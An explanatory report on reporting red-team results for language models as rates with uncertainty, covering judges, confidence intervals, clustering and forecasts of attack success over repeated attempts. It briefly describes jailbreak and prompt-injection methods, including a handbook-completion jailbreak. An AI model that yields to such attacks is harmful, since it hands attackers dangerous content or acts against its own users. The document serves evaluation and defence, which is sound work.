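# Reporting probabilistic red-team results to decision-makers

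## Why red-team results are rates, and how a report of them misleads

Red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Developers red-team language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) before release, and outside researchers and government institutes attack models already in use. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", and says one aim is to find behaviour that nobody foresaw.

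Red teaming began as a way of collecting examples. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon proves that the failure can happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and observe that red teams increasingly report numbers. This shift came about because a language model can refuse a request and then grant the same request a minute later, and a slight rewording can turn a refusal into an answer. One success or one refusal is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will fail. The useful finding is a rate, and the people who have to make decisions with it did not run the test and may never have seen one.

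### What a red team counts

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes one that shows the model an excerpt from an invented technical handbook with gaps in a late chapter. The missing text is the harmful content the attacker wants, but the model's apparent task is only to complete the page.

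In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its own user. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include instructions an attacker types in directly, and calls the hidden kind "indirect".

In either kind of attack, the goal is the harmful result the attacker wants, such as a working phishing site. A tester may write dozens of prompts for a single goal. Each attempt consists of one prompt, one response and a verdict on that response. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as three steps: an attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the model produces a response, and a judge returns 1 for success or 0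 for failure.

The judge may be a person, but in large tests it is nearly always a program, and the choice of program can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, which gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% under another judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 contained no refusal but also gave an attacker no help, because they only translated the request back into English.

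The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. The two shares can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts at one goal and succeeds once, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while most published figures are shares of goals.

### Two sources of variation

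A model's answer to a fixed prompt varies because the model chooses its words partly at random. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one, and a number called the seed determines the particular sequence of draws. Changing only the seed may change the answer.

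Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals vary between runs. He put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted every answer into refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so a tester who sent it once could have recorded any of the three verdicts. Changing the temperature caused some of this variation, but 13% to 24% of prompts still changed verdict when Larsen held the temperature at its highest setting and varied only the seed. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% changed verdict. Larsen attributes this to small differences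 in how graphics chips do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, their stricter judge rated at least one of the answers a success for the attacker.

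The judge can also add randomness to the result. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) illustrate this in *The Great Pretender* with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline. If the judge in effect labels the borderline ones at random, the measured rate can be anywhere from 70% to 100% without any change in the attack or the responses. In their experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points.

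Prompts also differ in their per-prompt success probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the failure on a single attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A single output either shows the harmful behaviour or does not, but the probability behind it can take any value, and for many of their prompts it was above zero but below 1%. In Larsen's data, requests to do with copyrighted material drew full compliance in 45.9% of runs, the highest share of any category, whereas requests about self-harm got nearly the same verdict every time. He explains this by saying that safety training gives a model clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is a harm at all.

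An average success rate can stay the same while the rates for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that temperature made no difference.

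Trying many prompts and repeating each prompt provide different information, so more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A red team that sends a thousand prompts once each can estimate the average success rate, but cannot tell whether any given failure would happen again. If it sends one prompt a thousand times, it gets a precise success rate for that prompt and no information about the rest. Many tests also discard information from repeated attempts. As Monteuuis and colleagues note, the standard method counts a prompt that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works all ten times.

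### Two models with the same rate

Suppose a red team tests two models with the same 100 prompts and sends each prompt ten times, which makes 1,000 attempts per model. Model A has a 4% chance of failing on every prompt. Model B fails 80% of the time on 5 of the prompts and never on the other 95. If the counts come out just as those chances predict, the results are these:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
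| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 40 | 40 |
| Attack success rate, as a share of attempts | 4% | 4% |
| Prompts that can produce a failure | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of failure on each of those prompts | 4% | 80% |

The single figure of 4% hides this difference.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A report of such a test can mislead by causing false reassurance, where the reader believes the risk is lower than the evidence supports, or false alarm, where the reader believes it is higher. Because both errors are defined by what the reader believes, a report can cause either one even if every word in it is true. Both are also judged against the evidence, not against what happens later. Someone who approves a model because a reassuring summary led them to underestimate the risk was falsely reassured, even if no one ever attacks the model.

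Model B's results can produce both. For example, a report could say, "The model's safeguards held in 96% of attacks." That sentence is accurate but falsely reassuring. A reader will naturally take it to mean that an attacker would almost always fail, but an attacker who has one of the five bad prompts would succeed four times in five.

The safeguards failed 40 times, all on the same five prompts, and held in all 950 attempts with the other 95. An equally accurate sentence, "Our testers broke through the model's safeguards 40 times," raises a false alarm because it leads the reader to imagine 40 separate weaknesses, or safeguards that fail whenever someone tests them.

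Too little testing can lead to the same two errors before anyone writes the report. Larsen warns that a test with one attempt per prompt may give a false sense of security or penalise a model unfairly, depending on the random seed.

### Who decides, and what

A model developer's release board decides whether to release a new model, delay it, or release it with more safeguards. Its members can usually question the testers and ask for another round of testing, which buyers mostly cannot do. A buyer such as a bank or a hospital has to decide whether to let a model read its documents and deal with its customers, and under what controls. For such a buyer, a prompt injection hidden in an incoming email may matter more than any jailbreak. A regulator decides whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to demand changes. Ministers have the broadest choice, since they can restrict a model,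 seek new law, or take no action.

Ministers and regulators often have to make decisions before the science is settled. If they act early, they may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait, serious harm may occur because safeguards are missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

According to the trade outlet CyberScoop, the Trump administration was alarmed by a report in which Amazon claimed a jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after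 weeks of negotiation and an agreement on new safeguards. To decide what one claimed jailbreak meant for a model already in public use, officials needed to know how reliably it worked, on how many goals, and what it gave an attacker that other tools did not.

### Four views of what to report

People who have thought about the problem disagree on what a report should tell decision-makers. The statistical view is that it should give a rate and its uncertainty. NIST is the most official body to hold this view, and its *New Report* announces guidance on statistical models meant to make AI evaluations in general more valid.

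Jones and colleagues (most of them at Anthropic) and Feng and colleagues (at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research) want reports to forecast how risk grows as attempts and use increase, because a deployed model receives far more prompts than testers can send.

Timm and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI take the security view and ask whether an attacker can break the model and what resources that would take. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. To count as universal, a method must have a success rate above 75% in at least one domain.

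On the severity view, a jailbreak should be graded by the harm it makes possible. Anthropic, as a company, holds this view. In July 2026 it published a draft five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), so that developers and governments could discuss a given jailbreak in the same terms.

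## The statistical view: report a rate with its uncertainty

The statistical view treats a red-team test like an opinion poll. A pollster questions a thousand people to learn about millions, and a red team sends a hundred prompts to learn how a model would respond to the many similar, unsent prompts. A second red team using the same method would write different prompts and measure a somewhat different rate, so on this view a report should give the rate with a range that shows how much such results could differ.

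*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the approach for language models. The paper is written for tests of ability, such as sets of mathematics questions, but the arithmetic is the same when a successful attack scores 1 and an unsuccessful one scores 0. The approach assumes that the questions in a test are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The average score on the test is then an estimate of the average over that population, which is what the tester wants to know.

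There is a strong case for publishing the range with the rate, because a release board can't tell from the percentage alone how precise it is. Two successes in 50 attempts and 40 in 1,000 both give a rate of 4%, but the smaller test is compatible with a true rate of 13%. Adding the range takes almost no extra work, since the red team already has the counts. Yet *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Some security researchers do publish ranges. *MemForm* (2026), which tests attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, gives one for each of its main attack success rates.

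### From a count to an interval

The usual range is a 95% confidence interval, and it starts from the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one over many repetitions of the test. For a rate p measured over n independent attempts, the formula is:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, p is 0.04 and the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, from about 2.8% to 5.2%. If many red teams repeated the test and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Readers often take the 95% to mean something else, as the section on how decision-makers read ranges discusses. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval's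 width takes four times as many attempts.

The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow that curve closely, but averages of a few do not. Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts and one succeeds. The formula then gives an interval of −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a rate can't be negative. If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

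The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It consists of every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate instead of from the measurement. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For one success in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6%. It extends much further above the measured 5% than below it, which is appropriate because a rate cannot be negative.

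The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, doesn't rely on the bell curve. Its lower end is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed. Its upper end is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For one success in 20, the interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size, but it is usually wider than necessary.

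Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared kinds of interval on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% intervals from the bell curve contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the test's own results thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

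The bell-curve interval can miss more often in a red-team report than the 7.5% found in simulation. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but red-team rates are often near zero, where the bell curve fits worst. With a true rate of 4% and 100 independent attempts, the interval contains the true rate only about 91% of the time, not the intended 95%.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S successes in N attempts, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. One success in 20 gives 1.2% to 23.8%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide, though a release board that fears false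 reassurance may prefer an interval that errs on the wide side. After running separate simulations, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for single rates and warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items.

### When one prompt gets many attempts

These formulas hold only if the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one gives no information about the next. That is true of Model A, which is equally likely to fail on every prompt, but not of Model B. A tester who has seen one of Model B's five bad prompts succeed knows that the same prompt will probably succeed again.

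Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. Here a cluster is the ten attempts at one prompt. For every pair of attempts in the same cluster, the analyst multiplies their differences from the overall average. The analyst then adds up these products, divides by n² and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error, which gives the square of the clustered one. If attempts at the same prompt tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When all clusters are the same size, the analyst can get practically the same answer more easily by averaging the ten attempts at each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

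Five of Model B's averages are 0.8 and the other 95 are 0. Their standard deviation is 0.175, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, nearly three times the ordinary figure of 0.62. The interval widens from 2.8–5.2% to 0.6–7.4%. Model B's 1,000 attempts therefore contain about as much information as 125 independent ones. Model A's clustered interval stays at about 2.8–5.2%.

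The adjustment can be just as large on real data. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. The clustered one was 3.05 times as large as the other on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a test that repeats each mathematics question in several languages. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

So the interval shows that Models A and B differ, but not how. To show how, the report also needs the share of prompts that produced any failure. For Model B, this is 5 in 100, with an exact interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. But this share can miss prompts that cause failures only some of the time. All 100 prompts can make Model A fail, but at 4% per attempt, only about 34 would do so within ten attempts, and a reader could easily conclude that the other 66 are safe.

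Even the clustered interval is rough when it depends on so few bad prompts. If the red team's hundred prompts had happened to include one bad prompt instead of five, the same method would have given an interval of −0.8% to 2.4%, which excludes the true 4%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered bell-curve interval was reliable on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that gives each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every test size.

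The formula for the uncertainty also shows when repeated attempts are worth their cost. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance = ( variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K ) / number of prompts

Raising K, the number of attempts per prompt, reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation within each prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the interval for either model would have been about ±3.8 points. Ten attempts cut this to ±1.2 points for Model A but only to ±3.4 for Model B. Model B's results vary so much between prompts that testing new prompts would have been a better use of the attempts. Repeats still help identify which prompts are bad, since Larsen estimates that a single attempt puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class.

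Prompts can form clusters too, for example when a red team writes ten variants of each of ten jailbreaks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of clustering on scores, using school mathematics problems made by varying the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points between draws. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

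Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Estimating that difference from earlier results and widening the interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) worked better. V is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates, about 0.74 in Qiu's data. A red team that reports "100 prompts" should therefore also report how many distinct jailbreak templates they came from.

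### The same prompts, or prompts like them

An interval can describe either of two quantities, and many reports do not make clear which. The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The estimate is usually about the same for both, the plain average, but they need different intervals.

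If the red team sent the same 100 prompts again, the only change would come from the model's random choice of words and any inconsistency in the judge. If it wrote 100 new prompts of the same kind, it might also happen to include more bad prompts, or fewer. The interval for the wider population is larger because it has to allow for this as well. For the two models the 95% intervals are roughly these:

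| What the interval describes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts, treated as independent | 2.8% to 5.2% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| The same 100 prompts, sent again | 2.8% to 5.2% | 3.4% to 4.6% |
| All prompts of the same kind | 2.8% to 5.2% | 0.6% to 7.4% |

For Model B, the ordinary interval is too wide for the fixed set and too narrow for the population. Someone checking whether last week's fix changed the results on a standard set of prompts needs the interval for the fixed set, while a regulator who wants to know about untested prompts needs the one for the population. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the population it represents.

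NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In such a model, the chance of success on a question depends on the AI system's overall ability and the question's difficulty. The analyst estimates the difficulties together, assuming they follow a common distribution, usually a bell curve. Keller and colleagues applied this method to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages and had narrower intervals.

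The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which is the difference between Models A and B. In NIST's example, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question, which is Model B's pattern. On logical fallacies, the pattern was closer to Model A's.

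The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. A bell curve describes Model B's prompts badly because they fall into two groups, 95 that never work and five that nearly always do. NIST points out that mixed models offer ways to check such assumptions. They can also include more sources of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The paper includes a term for how well a given model and scaffold work together on a given benchmark, since this can change a ranking even when the models' average performance stays the same. A red team that attacks a model inside one company's product should be similarly cautious about applying the result to another product.

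### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Decision-makers often want to know whether one model is safer than another, or whether an update helped. If both models received the same prompts, a paired comparison uses more of the information than computing an interval for each model and checking whether the intervals overlap. It takes the difference between the two models' results on each prompt and computes the standard error of those differences. A prompt that works on one model is more likely than average to work on the other, and taking differences cancels out whatever makes a prompt hard or easy for both.

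Suppose an earlier version of Model B failed 80% of the time on ten prompts, and an update fixed five of them. The attack success rate fell from 8% to 4%. Treating the two tests as unrelated gives an interval for the improvement of −1.8 to 9.8 percentage points, so the update may have had no effect. Pairing the results by prompt gives an interval of 0.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra testing, and recommends reporting the paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

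With so few changed prompts, however, the conclusion depends on the method. For paired yes-or-no results from small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. Arawjo later found that an older formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases and ran much faster. The formula adds one imaginary prompt to each kind of disagreement between the models before computing the interval. If each prompt counts as either failing or not, the update reduced the share of failing prompts by five percentage points, with a Bonett–Price interval of about −0.1 to 9.9. It is therefore fair to report the improvement as probable but not proven.

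A red team can use the same reasoning to plan the size of a test. In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points between two models, even with pairing. Many specialised tests are much smaller, so a report of "no significant difference" should state how large a difference the test could have detected.

### Attackers do not sample at random

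The main objection is that all these intervals assume random sampling, and neither red teams nor attackers sample at random. Testers write the prompts they think of or take them from a public collection. They can't draw a hundred at random from a list of "all prompts of this kind" because no such list exists. Berk and Freedman (2001) made the same objection to criminology in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, because researchers there computed standard errors from whatever records were available. If the population exists only as the thing the sample supposedly came from, they argue, "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." Miller's super-population is clearly open to this objection, since Miller describes it as hypothetical and unseen.

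They also show that a small departure from independence can make the usual standard error too small. In one simulation, a probation officer who has just cited someone for a violation has a 50% chance of citing the next person, and otherwise a 10% chance. For 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. In another version, the officer judges each case by a similar one among the last four, and the correct figure is 6.2. The correlation between neighbouring cases is then so low that an analyst would probably not notice it. Human red-teamers work in much the same way, since after a success they try variations on what worked.

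The objection is stronger for an attacker. Someone who keeps using one of Model B's bad prompts succeeds 80% of the time, which is far outside even the widest interval in the table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the measured rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for finding attacks, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers sampled. A change in any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. For Kaur, a sound conclusion requires more than a large enough sample. The test's inputs must also represent real use, and good results must carry over to prompts outside the test.

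Statisticians can answer part of this. The interval for a fixed set of prompts needs no imaginary population, because the model's words are sampled at random. A red team can also create a real population by listing several thousand combinations of goals and jailbreaks and drawing its prompts at random from the list. The interval then applies to that list, which readers can inspect. In both cases, the rate still doesn't predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

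An interval shows the minimum uncertainty in a rate, because it covers sampling error but not mistakes by the judge or a poor choice of prompts. Pollsters have long given the same warning. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) explains that the margin of error understates a poll's total error because it reflects only one source of error. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the results and finds that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) quotes a researcher who tells students to "at least double" any margin they see.

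Red teams have no such rule of thumb, because they have no election result to show them the true rate. They can still state the missing error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters report a total margin based on the largest possible mean square error. Mean square error is the squared standard error plus the squared bias. For Model B and an attacker who already has a bad prompt, the standard error is under two percentage points and the bias is 76 points.

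## The forecasting view: report how risk grows with attempts and use

A per-attempt success rate measures the risk from a single try, but attackers can try repeatedly, often with a program that sends thousands of prompts. Risk also grows with ordinary use. As Jones and colleagues point out, developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model answers billions a day. On the forecasting view, a report should therefore estimate how risk grows with both attempts and use at scales larger than the test.

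Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million queries of a certain kind. A test with 1,000 such queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers. In a billion such queries, the model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers.

### From one attempt to many

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

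1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 4% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 34% over ten attempts and about 50% over 17. Even a prompt that works on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. For a set of prompts, the red team has to apply it to each prompt and then average the results. Models A and B both fail on 4% of attempts, but the share of prompts that have failed at least once grows very differently:

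| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 5% |

Repeating prompts adds almost no risk with Model B, because five of the 100 prompts produce a harmful answer within the first few attempts and the other 95 never do. An attacker who needs one particular prompt to work would therefore prefer Model A, where repeating it nearly always succeeds. If any harmful answer will do, the attacker can send all 100 prompts once and would almost certainly succeed against either model.

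For a given average rate, the chance of success within k attempts is highest when every prompt has the same chance of working on each attempt. If the chances differ, many later attempts go to prompts that have already worked or that hardly ever will. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a measured figure far below it is a sign that the weakness is concentrated in some prompts.

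### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of how often prompt injections worked within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the figures as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test, according to Anthropic's system card. Gray Swan took its attacks from a competition among thousands of expert red-teamers and kept those that worked on several models, so 4.7% is the success rate of unusually strong attacks.

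If every goal had the same 4.7% chance of falling to each attempt, the formula would give 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures are lower, so some goals must be much harder to reach than others, or repeated attempts at one goal must tend to fail together. A simple split fits well:

| Attempts | Measured | Every goal at 4.7% | 63% of goals at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
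| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The split in the last column is invented, and other mixtures would fit too. But it shows how much information the figures for 10 and 100 attempts add to the single-attempt rate, which is the same in every column.

The number of attempts also changes how large a model's advantage looks. In the same chart, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 12.5% of the time with one attempt and 92.0% of the time within 100. Opus 4.5's rate was about three-eighths of Gemini's at one attempt but more than two-thirds of it at 100. Anthropic presented the results as the best of any leading model. The Decoder added in the headline of *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that the model "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". Both descriptions are accurate. Willison concluded that people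 who build on such models should design every application on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through.

It is unclear which types of attack the announcement's chart covers. The system card charts hidden instructions alone, and then together with direct attacks and jailbreaks. The title of the announcement's chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either version.

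Attacks succeed far less often against later models. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting this benchmark because Claude models' results on it were nearly perfect. On its replacement, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The two benchmarks use different attacks and attempt counts, so these figures don't measure the improvement since Opus 4.5. The section on comparing rates discusses this problem.

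The Opus 5 system card also contains a real counterpart to Models A and B. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of a set of scenarios, with the model's extended thinking on and additional safeguards off. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, 0.54% succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine. This suggests that the computer-use failures come from one weakness, which may be fixable.

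### Forecasting further attempts at the same goals

Red teams can rarely make thousands of attempts at every goal. Feng and colleagues propose making fewer, estimating how the chance of success varies between goals, and using that estimate to predict what more attempts would achieve. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more goals have a chance of success close to zero.

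The analyst makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. This method allows for luck, so if a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, its chance is treated as small and unknown rather than zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives the expected share of goals that N attempts would fail to reach. For large N, this share approximately follows a power law. It is close to a constant divided by N^α, so every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks it by about the same factor.

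The constant cancels out when the analyst starts from a measured result. Writing ASR@n for the share of goals reached within n attempts, the forecast is:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The Opus 4.5 figures illustrate the arithmetic, although a proper estimate of α needs the counts for each goal. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of goals not reached fell from 66.4% to 37.0%, so α is about 0.25. The formula then forecasts that 1 − 0.37 × (100/1,000)^0.25, or about 79%, of goals will be reached within 1,000 attempts. The invented split in the table above fits the same three measurements but gives 63% at 1,000 attempts, with no further rise after that. Three percentages are not enough to tell which forecast is better, so a red team should publish the number of successes for each goal if it wants others to be able to check its forecast.

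Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, then ran the 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, missed by 12.04 points because it treats any request with no success in the first 100 attempts as permanently safe. In one combination, the simple forecast was 77% and their Beta forecast was 89%, while the true figure was 93%.

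This is good evidence that the method works on weak targets. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and in half of the combinations more than 97% of requests eventually succeeded. It is less clear how well the method works on a model that resists most attacks. A Beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 results at 1 and 10 attempts would have predicted about 85% at 100, but the measured figure was 63%. In the paper's own test, by contrast, forecasts were below the true figure in nine of the 12 combinations.

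The same experiments show why the growth curve matters when a red team chooses its attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters the letters of a request did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. A report can also forecast how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. For one combination, Feng and colleagues predicted that succeeding on 95% of requests would take 466 attempts; the measured number was 484.

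### Does growth follow a power law?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent does not stay fixed. In tests on small open models, the exponent corresponding to α kept rising with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's explanation is that a Beta distribution overstates how many requests have a near-zero chance of success. If there are fewer of these requests, repeated attempts exhaust them sooner, and a forecast with a fixed exponent makes the model look safer than it is.

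Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a request's chance of success follows a bell curve. Using data from up to 100 attempts to predict the share of requests still unreached after 10,000, this version was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other. On the smaller model, the two forecasts diverged only when less than 0.1% of requests remained unreached, a difference that would not change any release board's decision. On the larger model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts.

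Biroli also disputes a finding by Halder and colleagues that growth eventually switches from a power law to an exponential. Biroli attributes the switch to the limited size of the test set, in this case 400 requests, rather than to the model. Once nearly all the requests have succeeded, the curve depends on the single hardest one. If that request has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of still failing after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which is exponential.

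Biroli's evidence is also limited, because the models were small and most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of a prompt instead of rewording it. Feng and colleagues checked forecasts at ten times the number of attempts they had made, and Biroli at a hundred times. The choice of curve matters more the further a forecast extends, so a report should print the number of attempts tested next to the number forecast.

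The judge's errors also accumulate with attempts, whatever the shape of the risk curve. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless responses successes, a goal that no attempt can reach has a 63% chance of counting as reached within 100 attempts. When Biroli had people check responses from one model, they confirmed only 14% of the successes that the main automated judge had recorded. Biroli's forecasts held up under stricter judges, but the absolute rates changed with the judge. Before publishing a figure for many attempts, a red team should have someone read the successes behind it, especially for goals with only one success.

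### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger crowd

Risk can grow through new prompts as well as through repeated attempts at a fixed list of goals. A deployed model receives many new prompts, and a few may work better than anything the red team tried. Jones and colleagues forecast how well the most effective of these will work. Their method works even if every test prompt produced a refusal, as long as the analyst can measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the harmful output on one attempt.

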